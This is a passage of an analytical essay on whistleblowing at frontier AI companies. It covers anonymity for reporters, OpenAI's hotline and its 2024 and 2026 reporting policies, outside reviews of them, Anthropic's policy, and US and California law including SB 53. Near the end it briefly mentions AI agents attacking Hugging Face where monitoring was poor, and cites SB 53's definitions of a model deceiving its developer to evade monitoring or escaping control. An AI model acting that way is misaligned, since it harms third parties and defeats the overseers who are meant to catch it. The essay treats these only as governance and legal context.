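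The Right to Warn letter does not specify a technology for anonymous reporting. Newspapers have long accepted tips through SecureDrop, an open-source system that uses the Tor network to hide where a message comes from. A company could let staff send reports from their own devices through a similar system. Most employees could not check the code themselves, but they could rely on an expert they chose.

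A board would also want to know that a report came from an employee and not from a competitor or a prankster. A cryptographic tool called a ring signature lets someone prove that they belong to a list of people without revealing which one they are. If the list covered all current and former staff, the directors could rule out outsiders without learning who wrote the report.

### A worked example

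In a hypothetical case, a firm with 3,000 employees plans to release a model in a month. An engineer learns that the firm has skipped an important safety test. Only 15 people know this, and five of them, including the engineer, have already objected to their managers. The engineer reports the skipped test to the board through software that hides the sender's name perfectly.

If the report contained nothing distinctive, a manager guessing at random among all 3,000 employees would have a 0.03% chance of naming the engineer. But the report mentions the skipped test, so the writer is almost certainly one of the 15, and the chance rises to about 7% even though the software has worked as intended. The manager also remembers which five people objected. If people who objected are ten times as likely to write to the board as people who didn't, the chance for each of the five is 10 in 60, or about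 17%, which is 500 times the chance of a random guess among all employees.

A vindictive manager could also retaliate without being certain who wrote the report. There is an 83% chance that the writer is one of the five, and the manager could keep all of them out of the next launch meeting, punishing at least four people who hadn't written the report. Familiar phrasing, or a report sent the morning after an argument, would narrow the list further.

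Waiting would make the engineer harder to identify. If the firm circulated a summary of its testing after three weeks, so that 150 people knew about the skipped test and 15 had objected, the chance of picking out the engineer would fall to about 3.5% on the same assumptions. But the directors would then have only a week to act before the release.

The engineer could also write more generally, saying for example that the firm is about to release a model without finishing its own tests. If 200 people know that testing is behind schedule and 20 have complained, the chance that the engineer sent the report is about 2.6%. The directors would have less detail, but they could ask for the full test records of the last few releases. Managers might think this was a routine request, and the records would show the missing test.

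An outside intermediary avoids some of this loss of detail. The engineer could give an independent expert the whole story, and the expert could confirm it and tell the board only that it should look at testing before the release. The expert may learn who the engineer is, so the engineer would rely partly on confidentiality instead of anonymity, but the firm's managers can't fire the expert or read the expert's files. The firm would have to agree in advance to let staff share confidential information this way, or the engineer could be in breach of contract.

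AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes an existing but limited service of this kind, Third Opinion, which lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts. Insiders are supposed to ask without revealing confidential information, so the experts can help them decide whether a concern is justified but can't examine the documents and report to the board.

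### When staff could go public

The principle on public disclosure is the most controversial, and it depends on whether the company has an adequate anonymous process. The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Beyond that, there are three cases:

- If there is no adequate process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees keep their freedom to tell the public.
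- If there is one, they should use it first.
- If they have used it and it has failed, they can go public and the company should not retaliate.

This gives the company a reason to build a good process, because staff would then have to try it before talking to a journalist. A hotline that reached only the company's own staff would not count as adequate, even if it kept callers fully anonymous.

Saunders gives an example of the process failing. AICorp allows itself 30 days to explain how it will deal with a concern. An employee called Eve waits 30 days, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can. Saunders says the principle would not protect Eve if she instead skipped the process and posted a rant on Twitter that included the company's intellectual property.

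It is less clear what should happen if the directors reply within 30 days that they have looked into the matter and disagree. Eve might think they had dismissed a serious danger, while they might think they had done their job. The letter has no test for whether the process has failed in this case, and Saunders says the principles would need more detail before anyone could implement them. A reasonable rule might be that the process has failed if nobody with relevant expertise examined the evidence, but not merely because the directors disagreed with the employee.

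### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held responded that the company was proud of its record on safety and that "rigorous debate is crucial given the significance of this technology". Axios reported that OpenAI also pointed to its anonymous Integrity Line and its week-old Safety and Security Committee. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story, adds that OpenAI held regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and its leaders kept office hours for staff with concerns.

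None of this amounted to accepting or rejecting the principles, but OpenAI had already met some of what the signatories wanted.

| Request | What OpenAI had or offered in June 2024 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No bans on criticism | It had dropped them in May, except where they were mutual | Mostly |
| Anonymous reporting | The Integrity Line | Yes |
| Anonymity that the reporter can check | Nothing beyond its assurance | No |
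| A process that reaches the board | Question sessions with directors, and a board committee | Partly |
| A process that reaches regulators and independent experts | Nothing in its reply | No |
| A culture of open criticism | Question sessions and office hours | Hard to judge |
| No retaliation for going public after other processes fail | Nothing in its reply | No |

The question sessions were probably the most useful item on OpenAI's list, because they let employees speak to directors without going through a manager. They would suit someone asking how the board reviews a launch, but would be much less suitable for the hypothetical engineer, who would have to mention a skipped test in front of colleagues and perhaps executives.

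The new committee, which still included Altman, was also of limited help because OpenAI's reply did not include a way for staff to write to the committee anonymously. An employee could have used an anonymous channel or contacted directors directly, but there is no sign that OpenAI offered a way to do both at once.

Ziegler told CNN that it was really hard to tell from outside how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments. He wanted processes that let employees speak out "in targeted ways". Saunders made a similar request to senators in September 2024, asking for a clear point of contact and legal protection for employees who used it (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*).

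### Objections and replies

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He argued that disclosing confidential information from AI companies could be "outright dangerous" and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to do it. He thought a narrower request to discuss risks without confidential material would have been enough.

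"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration, since employees would first have to use an adequate process if one existed. Achiam's alternative would also not help someone whose evidence is a confidential test result. But he was right that the public-disclosure principle relies heavily on each employee's judgement, and nobody can take back a secret after publishing it.

thezvi also thinks the principle goes too far, because no company could credibly promise not to retaliate and the threat of leaks would do a lot of damage. He would keep the other three, and expect people to break the rules and accept the consequences if the danger were bad enough. He does think it highly reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people who sound the alarm. This seems like a sensible compromise. Someone who discloses a grave danger might still lose their job, but not their savings or their career.

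The worry about secrets is a much weaker objection to anonymous reports to the board, because directors are entitled to know the company's secrets. Sending reports to an independent organisation is riskier, since the organisation would become an attractive target for hackers, especially if several AI companies used it. It could reduce the risk by asking for as little technical detail as possible and deleting what it no longer needed.

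Achiam also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to meetings if they thought a colleague might block a launch or criticise it later. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that teams there had sought her views on launches, knowing that she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience shows that the prediction doesn't always come true, but her objections were made in person. An anonymous report makes everyone who knew the facts a suspect, and managers might respond by telling fewer people next time. In the invented firm, cutting the group from 15 to five would also make the next reporter easier to identify.

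Anonymous channels also make it easier to raise false alarms, because people risk less by sending a weak or malicious report. If a reviewer spent ten hours on each of 20 reports and only one was serious, finding it would take 200 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can easily afford that. The channel should let reviewers ask anonymous reporters questions, so that reviewers can drop weak reports sooner.

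Directors are badly placed to review these reports themselves. Most could not judge whether a skipped test mattered, and if they asked the company's managers, they might be asking the people who had skipped it. The independent organisation would partly solve this, since the signatories wanted it to have relevant expertise. It could tell directors which reports deserved attention and what to ask for. The board could also hire technical staff who reported only to the directors, which would keep more secrets inside the company.

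A last worry is that people would go to the board without first discussing the problem with their colleagues. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first tried to deal with the problem internally. This is somewhat reassuring, though award recipients are an unusual group and the SEC's programme is not an anonymous line to the board. Aschenbrenner also showed his memo to colleagues and leaders before he sent it to directors. The channel could ask reporters whether they had raised the matter with the team responsible, and if not, why not. It should not require them to have done so, because managers will first suspect people who have objected openly of making the report.

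### What developers have adopted

No AI developer is publicly known to have adopted all four principles. Several have adopted parts of them, most often the ban on nondisparagement clauses. Anthropic began removing such clauses from its standard severance agreements in June 2024. According to AIWI, Anthropic also said that people who had signed one were free to say so and that it would not enforce the old terms. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of experts grade AI companies, criticises Meta for enforcing a nondisparagement agreement.

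Anonymous reporting has also spread, though not in the form the signatories asked for. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The channel's scope is narrower than the letter's "risk-related concerns", because a model can be dangerous in ways the rules do not cover. The Future of Life Institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

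The developers' own answers to a survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) are more encouraging. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they used technical measures to protect anonymous reporters. xAI said it allowed anonymous reports but specified no such measures. The survey did not ask whether reporters could check the protection themselves.

OpenAI also told the institute that staff could report to a board member or board committee, an external third party, or a government authority. As described, these options are close to the three recipients in the letter. But OpenAI's published policy did not list directors among its examples of people to contact, and OpenAI did not say in its survey answer whether the third party knew anything about AI or only passed messages to the company.

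The protection for employees who go public is the least clear. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, which looks too generous for OpenAI. The company claimed in the survey to protect outside disclosures broadly, but it named only government agencies as recipients and said that its confidentiality clauses could limit public disclosure. An employee who relied on the institute's score and gave a newspaper a confidential test result would be taking a serious risk.

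## OpenAI's hotline and its written policies on raising concerns

OpenAI's hotline was about two months old when the company cited it in reply to the Right to Warn letter. The hotline resulted from the dispute over Altman's dismissal. In December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

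OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's review when it ended in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not require dismissal. The new board also announced governance changes, including a tighter conflict-of-interest policy, extra board committees, and a whistleblower hotline that all employees and contractors could use anonymously.

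The Integrity Line opened in April. Kwon gave senators a March date, but he may have meant the board's announcement. Staff can use the line at any hour. According to OpenAI, its Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security teams handle reports of legal or policy violations, and certain issues may also go to the Audit Committee.

So the directors created the hotline, but company staff receive the reports. That makes sense for expenses fraud or harassment, which directors have no time to investigate. But it would have done little to help Murati or Sutskever, because their complaint was about the chief executive.

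### The October 2024 policy

OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy, a three-page document, in October 2024. According to AIWI, OpenAI was the first developer of frontier AI (the most advanced models) to publish such a policy.

OpenAI told staff they had a responsibility to report suspected misconduct and to speak up when in doubt. They could go to a manager, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line. OpenAI asked them not to investigate themselves, since this might compromise the company's own investigation. People who gave their names might hear about the result, "as appropriate and on a case-by-case basis", and the policy set no deadlines.

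Company investigators looked into alleged misconduct. OpenAI had a process for sending certain categories of complaint directly to the Audit Committee, but did not publish a list of them. Complaints about business or policy decisions, including research plans and launches, went to the teams responsible for the subject.

The policy did not mention the Safety and Security Committee, even though the committee had gained the power the month before to delay a launch.

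The 2024 policy's examples of reportable concerns included violations of company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI. A worry about a launch could therefore lead to an investigation if the employee pointed to a broken rule, but the same worry might otherwise go back to the launch team.

### What changed in January 2026

The rewritten policy is 13 pages long, though much of the extra length is definitions and an appendix of rules for particular countries. These are the changes that matter most to someone with a concern about safety:

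| Subject | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Objection to a launch or to research | Goes to the team responsible | If it is an AI Safety Concern, Compliance reviews it and may pass it to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC |
| Breach of an internal AI safety policy | Misconduct | Misconduct if intentional, and otherwise probably an AI Safety Concern |
| Notice to the Audit Committee | Certain categories go there directly | OpenAI "may" notify it about serious allegations |
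| Deadlines for Misconduct | None | Acknowledgement within two business days, and an update within 30 days |
| Deadlines for AI Safety Concerns | None | None |
| Attempts to identify an anonymous reporter | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Meaning of retaliation | Not defined | Defined, including subtler forms such as isolating someone |

The biggest improvement is that employees who object to a launch no longer have to take the objection back to the launch team. They can take it to Compliance, and the policy now names the SSC as a possible destination. The policy also covers emerging risks from new capabilities and inadequate safeguards, so employees can raise a concern without showing that a rule was broken.

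But Compliance passes a concern to the SSC only "as appropriate", and OpenAI does not list any concern that must go there.

The deadlines also apply only to reports of Misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge those within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. Someone who raises an AI Safety Concern can expect to hear when the review is over, but OpenAI has not committed to a deadline for finishing it. In many cases the safety concern is the more urgent of the two, because a warning about a launch may be almost useless the day after the model comes out, while a fraud investigation can usually wait a week.

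OpenAI also states that a safety review is not a formal investigation. For Misconduct, the company checks that whoever takes the case has no conflict of interest, and an investigator then gathers documents and interviews the people involved. The procedure for safety concerns includes neither step. Compliance might do both anyway, but an employee has no written commitment to rely on if the expert Compliance consults is a manager who approved the launch.

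The 2026 policy may be weaker than the 2024 policy in one respect. Under the earlier policy, investigators could look into any violation of an AI safety policy. OpenAI's list of Misconduct now includes only intentional violations, so if a team forgot to run a required test, the omission would probably fall under the slower, less formal procedure unless it also broke a law. But OpenAI's general definition of Misconduct still covers any conduct that violates company policy, so Compliance could interpret the 2026 policy either way.

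This is awkward for the person reporting. An evaluator can often see that a test is missing but not whether somebody left it out on purpose. Finding out requires an investigation, which under the policy starts from a credible allegation of a violation.

The change on the Audit Committee is harder to judge. "May notify" is weaker than a process for escalating some categories directly, so employees have less reason to expect the committee to hear about their cases. But this doesn't prove that the committee now hears about fewer cases, because the 2024 wording only described what the company did, and that process could still exist in a document OpenAI hasn't published.

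### Whether OpenAI can look for an anonymous reporter

The 2024 policy prohibited OpenAI's staff from "seeking out the identity" of anyone who reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. The 2026 version omits that sentence. It still includes OpenAI's assurance that it cannot see identifying metadata, and its promises to respect requests for anonymity and to ask follow-up questions through the line without learning who is answering.

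Lack of access to metadata stops someone from looking up who sent a report, but it doesn't stop a manager from reading the report, listing the people who knew about the problem, and questioning each of them. The old ban prohibited that. As the example of the skipped test and its 15 possible reporters showed, the contents of a report will often reveal more about who sent it than the software does.

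OpenAI might still punish a manager who tried to find out who had reported a concern. The 2026 definition of retaliation includes adverse actions intended to discourage people from raising concerns, which could cover such an attempt. The old ban may also survive in the employee handbook. But a flat ban is easier to enforce than one that requires showing what the manager intended, and it is hard to see what OpenAI gained by dropping it.

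OpenAI's policies promise European staff more confidentiality. In the EU appendix, the company promises not to reveal the identity of a person who reports a concern, or information from which someone could deduce it, to anyone other than authorised personnel without that person's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. The main policy, which covers staff in San Francisco, limits information to people with a strict need to know but does not mention consent.

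### One skipped test under three sets of rules

Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI believes that the company has skipped a required safety test on a model due out in two weeks. The team's managers say that an earlier test was close enough. The evaluator disagrees and wants the directors to know before the launch. The table lists three different times and shows who could stop the concern from reaching the directors at each one.

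| Date | Who can stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | The evaluator's manager | Decides that the earlier test was good enough |
| Autumn 2023 | Executives | Approve the launch and don't tell the board |
| Autumn 2023 | A director, if the evaluator knows one | Lets the matter drop |
| October 2024 | Whoever takes the report | Treats it as an objection to a launch and returns it to the team |
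| October 2024 | The investigator | Finds that nobody broke a rule |
| October 2024 | Whoever applies the escalation process | Decides that it is not a matter for the Audit Committee |
| January 2026 | The evaluator's manager, if the evaluator starts there | Considers the discussion closed |
| January 2026 | Compliance and the experts it consults | Conclude that the right people made the decision |
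| January 2026 | Senior leadership or the SAG | Receive the concern and don't pass it to the SSC |

In the autumn of 2023, the evaluator had no procedure to follow. The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review reached directors in Sutskever's memo, but Sutskever was a director himself. An evaluator who wasn't on the board would have had to find a director and persuade them to take an interest.

By October 2024 the evaluator could use a hotline and had a good argument that this was Misconduct, because the test was required. If the company's investigators agreed, the case might have gone to the Audit Committee, whose members would still have had to quickly alert the SSC, the committee with authority over launches. If whoever took the report saw it as a disagreement about research judgement, it would have gone back to the managers who had said the earlier test was close enough.

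In January 2026 the evaluator can report anonymously, and Compliance can send the concern to the SSC the same day. This is the fastest official route yet to people who can hold back the model. But Compliance could send it to the SAG instead, which only advises leadership, and leadership might release the model anyway.

Many warnings can fail to reach the SSC even if everyone who handles them is conscientious. If a manager, Compliance and senior leadership each pass on 80% of the serious concerns they receive, and judge them independently, the SSC hears about only 51% of the concerns first raised with a manager. If the evaluator goes straight to Compliance and Compliance writes straight to the SSC, the figure is 80%. Everyone in the chain would probably hear the same explanation from the launch team, so their judgements would not be independent. The SSC would then hear about more than half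 of the concerns, but those it missed would tend to be the ones the team could explain away most convincingly.

The launch could also happen before the evaluator gets an answer. If the report had counted as Misconduct, OpenAI would have aimed to acknowledge it within two business days, but the 30-day update could still have arrived 16 days after the launch. For an AI Safety Concern, Compliance has no deadline for telling the SSC or replying. Requiring Compliance to send the SSC any unresolved concern about a launch before that launch would fix most of this and take very little effort.

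### OpenAI's reasons for the design

OpenAI prefers to settle safety concerns in ordinary discussion because such concerns need so much context. It also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it was, OpenAI says, disagreement alone does not mean that something has gone wrong.

Screening reports before they reach the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is reasonable up to a point. Hundreds of people work on a major model, and if every disagreement went to the SSC, its part-time members would soon stop reading the reports, so someone has to sort them. OpenAI chose Compliance because that team manages the hotline, tracks each concern and brings in experts.

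The problem is the stated goal of Compliance's review, which is to determine whether the right decision makers are deciding, or have decided, on the basis of sufficient information. The review should work well when the people in charge don't know about a problem. If the executives who approved the launch thought the required test had been done, they lacked information they needed, and Compliance ought to tell them.

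The January 2026 standard works much less well when executives knew about a concern and went ahead anyway. According to The New York Times, executives had heard the two employees' warnings about monitoring and still wanted the tests to move quickly. A reviewer applying the standard could have concluded that the right people had the facts and had made their decision. There is no public sign that either employee used the Integrity Line.

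The "right decision makers" for a major model presumably include the members of the SSC, which has approval rights over safety and security decisions. If so, Compliance should check whether they know about the skipped test. OpenAI doesn't spell this out, so an evaluator using the hotline may want to ask directly whether the SSC knows that the test did not happen.

OpenAI says it bans revealing trade secrets because its technology has implications for US national security. This is a reasonable argument against publishing a model's inner workings, but not against showing a complaint to directors.

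### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative found

AIWI reviewed the 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles for internal whistleblowing systems and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. It sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company. Its reviewers included an employment lawyer, a former Apple employee who had faced retaliation, and Wim Vandekerckhove, who led work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems.

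The reviewers' first complaint was that the legal team was too involved. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made the same point, arguing that the lawyers receiving reports would also have to defend the company against them. AIWI also found no board-level accountability for the system, no measure of whether it worked, and no commitment to reply to people who used it.

In January 2026 AIWI compared the new policy with its own 13 recommendations. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical, and called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the findings, so it is unclear how many of the changes AIWI prompted.

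The three critical improvements were the larger role for Compliance, the separate category for AI safety, and the deadlines. AIWI said its concerns about the first two were partly addressed and that the deadlines dealt with its feedback directly. Its view of the deadlines was too generous, since they don't apply to AI Safety Concerns. For an evaluator worried about a launch, the 2026 policy has not fixed the silence AIWI complained about.

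AIWI was stricter about what was still missing:

- **Independence.** OpenAI has not explained how far Compliance is independent of the legal team, HR and executives.
- **Appeal.** An employee who disagrees with the outcome has no stated way to appeal or to take the matter to the SSC.
- **Reporting to the board.** The policy includes no regular report to directors on how staff use the system or what comes of it.
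- **Enforceability.** OpenAI has not said whether an employee could enforce its promise of no retaliation in court, where no statute already applies.

AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do some of these things without writing them down. It also found gaps when it compared the policy with California's new AI law.

The lack of a right of appeal would be the easiest gap to fix. An evaluator whose concern Compliance had closed could send a form to the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, with Compliance's reasons attached. Most people would not appeal over a small matter, and the chair could read the remaining appeals in an evening.

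Regular reports to directors would also help them notice patterns across complaints. Compliance could reasonably close a single complaint about insufficient monitoring, since it may look like a difference of opinion. But if Compliance separately closed six such complaints from four teams, nobody on the SSC would see that together they looked like a problem.

AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure overstates the risk of reporting internally, because most whistleblowers start inside the company. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) gives figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which people who first reported internally account for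 75% of successful cases and 95% of retaliation cases. If both percentages described the same population, those people would be about six times as likely to face retaliation as those who didn't report internally first.

They don't describe the same population, so six is only a rough guide. Part of the difference must also come from the SEC keeping its sources' names confidential, since a company can't punish someone it doesn't know about. An anonymous hotline could narrow the gap if staff trusted it.

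### What OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute

OpenAI described its system more favorably in two surveys by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, before the rewrite. In both, it said that the people handling reports could independently start investigations, including of senior management, and hire outside experts without approval. It also said that the board or Audit Committee, alongside Compliance or Legal and HR, had primary responsibility for the system.

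If all of that is right, the system is more independent than the published policies suggest, and some of AIWI's worries are about poor drafting. But these are the company's own answers to multiple-choice questions, and some don't fit together well. When the Future of Life Institute asked how investigators got technical expertise, OpenAI said only that they could consult its internal AI experts. It did not select the option of a budget for hiring outside AI experts without management's approval, and permission to hire such experts is not much use without money to pay them.

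AIWI left open whether the "subject matter experts" who help Compliance review safety concerns come from inside or outside OpenAI. Judging by these answers, they are probably OpenAI employees. Employees know the models best, but the few who understand a particular test may well work for the managers who decided to skip it.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said in July that it had no specific timelines for acknowledging, updating or resolving a report. OpenAI said the same in November. Google DeepMind claimed to acknowledge reports within seven days and reach an outcome within 90, and said that people who made reports had a right to go to regulators if it missed those deadlines. AIWI thinks that companies that keep their policies private are unlikely to have stronger systems than OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's answer is some evidence against this, though outsiders can't check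 it against the company's internal policies.

When asked which concerns its policy explicitly covered, OpenAI did not select misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators, evaluators or the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave OpenAI no points for protecting reports of such statements, and gave Anthropic and Google DeepMind eight points each.

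The 2026 policy doesn't explicitly close this gap. An evaluator might learn that managers had told an outside tester the skipped test was complete. The evaluator could report this as Misconduct if the lie broke a law or company rule. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to explain how the lie could cause harm. But OpenAI invites staff to report things that aren't on its list, so Compliance would have no good reason to turn the report away.

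Protection for former employees is another weak point. OpenAI told the institute that its ban on retaliation covered current employees and contractors. The 2026 policy extends protection to former employees where EU law requires it, but its general definition of personnel does not mention them. After the dispute over exit agreements, a sentence covering former staff everywhere would have been an obvious addition.

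### How Anthropic's policy compares

Anthropic published its own policy in December 2025. It is much narrower than OpenAI's because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says other internal policies, which it had not published at the time, cover other misconduct.

An evaluator reporting a skipped test might find Anthropic's procedure simpler. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the test, the evaluator would report the omission to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, and nobody would have to decide whether it was intentional. A report about Kaplan's own behaviour would go to the company's president. OpenAI's policy doesn't name an alternative recipient for complaints about a particular executive.

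OpenAI's system is better for someone worried about a danger that the company's rules don't cover. It also sends reports to Compliance first, whereas Anthropic sends them to an executive who is responsible for the rules in question and might be reluctant to find that the company had broken them. Both systems rely on a senior insider to recognise a problem that may embarrass the company.

Anthropic has gone further in promising to check whether its system works, committing to ongoing monitoring and to internal and external reviews of compliance with the policy. AIWI says Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to make such a commitment publicly. Anthropic has also informally shared some information with METR about use of the system.

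The Information reported that OpenAI's update could push other AI companies to follow, though they may be reluctant. The newsletter also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. It said that one company, which it did not name, had answered AIWI's campaign for published policies with a cease-and-desist letter.

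### How much staff use the Integrity Line

OpenAI was still directing readers to the January policy in July 2026, and there is no public sign of a later version. The company has not published figures on how many people have used the Integrity Line since April 2024, how many reports concerned AI safety, or how many reached either board committee.

AIWI suggests that companies track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the people who report are. The anonymous share would be particularly interesting at OpenAI now, because in October 2026 Korbak and colleagues urged the company to reaffirm publicly that staff can raise concerns both internally and externally. If employees had become more afraid to speak, the anonymous share would probably have risen or the number of reports would have fallen.

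It would be even more useful to know how many safety concerns Compliance resolved before the launch in question. If staff had sent 40 warnings about launches and Compliance had resolved 35 in time, the lack of a deadline would matter little. If it had resolved ten in time, the people who sent the other 30 would have had good reason to write to a director instead. OpenAI could publish this figure without naming a model or revealing anything about the people who reported.

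## What the law requires of an internal reporting channel

OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who raises a concern in good faith, but an employee may not be able to enforce that promise in court. Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason that isn't illegal. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates no enforceable right unless the company explicitly grants one and doesn't disclaim it in the employment contract. Such disclaimers are standard at US technology companies.

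Suppose an evaluator tells Compliance that a model gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines, and loses their job a week later. OpenAI would class the report as an AI Safety Concern, and it forbids managers from punishing anyone for raising one. If a statute protected the report, a judge would decide whether the evaluator had been punished for making it. Otherwise, the evaluator would probably have to rely on OpenAI to find that its own managers had broken its rule.

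### Reports made only inside the company

The US Dodd-Frank Act lets whistleblowers sue an employer that retaliates, but only if they have reported to the SEC, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers said Digital Realty had dismissed him for telling senior management about suspected securities violations. He could not sue under Dodd-Frank because he had not told the SEC.

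An OpenAI employee who told only Compliance or a director that the company was misleading investors about its safety tests would not have Dodd-Frank's protection. The employee would gain it by also sending the report to the SEC before any retaliation. OpenAI strongly encourages staff to use its internal channels, but someone who used only those channels could have less protection than someone who had gone to the regulator. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center, which generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially where company lawyers handle the reports.

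The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports of fraud, but mainly at companies with listed shares. It could become more useful to OpenAI's staff if the company completes the stock market listing it filed for in June 2026. Neither act would help someone whose concern is unrelated to fraud or investors.

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, is more helpful. It protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to the government or, within the company, to a person with authority over them or a colleague with the authority to investigate. But it does not protect a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

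### What SB 53 added

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. That January, LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds.

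SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If OpenAI's published framework requires a test, skipping that test is now illegal, and any employee with reasonable cause to believe this has happened can report it under section 1102.5.

The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. An evaluator who learns that managers lied to an outside tester about a required test can now cite this prohibition.

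An employee who warns about a danger that breaks no law is protected only if they are a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and unauthorised access to model weights that causes injury or property damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

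The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
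- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acting without it in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. New York's law protects warnings of significant harm to even one person. LawAI also worries that the threshold will discourage reporting because people can't calculate the harm.

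For example, an evaluator might think there is a 2% chance that a model will help someone release a pathogen that kills 1,000 people. The act's threshold seems to apply to the size of the possible incident rather than the expected toll of 20 deaths. The warning should therefore qualify if a court considers 2% a "material" risk, a term for which the act gives no figure.

An employee who had warned about poor monitoring before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face would have faced a similar problem. That kind of incident fits the definition well, but the employee would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that an attack could injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. If OpenAI's published framework required the monitoring, reporting a breach of the framework would have been much easier.

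### What has to reach the directors

Large developers must give covered employees a "reasonable" internal process for reporting anonymously. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and what the company has done in response. They must share the reports and the company's responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance decides whether a safety concern goes any further. The quarterly duty in SB 53 could change that, because a report made through the required process should reach the directors even if Compliance thinks it is wrong. Compliance could still decide that a report falls outside the act, so an employee would do well to cite SB 53 and name the danger or breach.

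A quarterly report to the directors is too slow for most launches. If an evaluator complains two weeks before a launch, at a random point in the quarter, there is only about a 15% chance that the next report will come before the launch.

It is also unclear whether the duty extends to the whole Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The act refers to the developer's officers and directors. If the developer is OpenAI Group PBC, that leaves out Christiano and the SSC's chair, Kolter, who attend the PBC's board meetings only as observers. They may well see the reports there, but the law does not clearly require OpenAI to share the reports with them.

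If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the law doesn't require OpenAI to share the complaint with that person. OpenAI could therefore show a complaint about Altman to the other directors without showing it to him, which is what Sutskever tried to achieve with disappearing e-mail. As written, however, the exception doesn't forbid anyone to tell the accused.

SB 53 less clearly protects an employee who writes directly to a director. It protects covered employees' reports to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A director might count as a person with authority over the employee, but directors usually act as a board and don't individually give employees orders. The argument would be even harder to make for a director who sits only on the Foundation's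 board. I expect a court would be sympathetic, since it would be odd to protect a warning to a team leader but not one to the board. A cautious employee could send the same report to their manager or the attorney general.

Covered employees can make reports under SB 53 through California's whistleblower hotline. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that existing law requires the attorney general to keep callers' identities confidential during the initial review. LawAI's claim that reports to the attorney general carry no guarantee of confidentiality therefore seems slightly too pessimistic.

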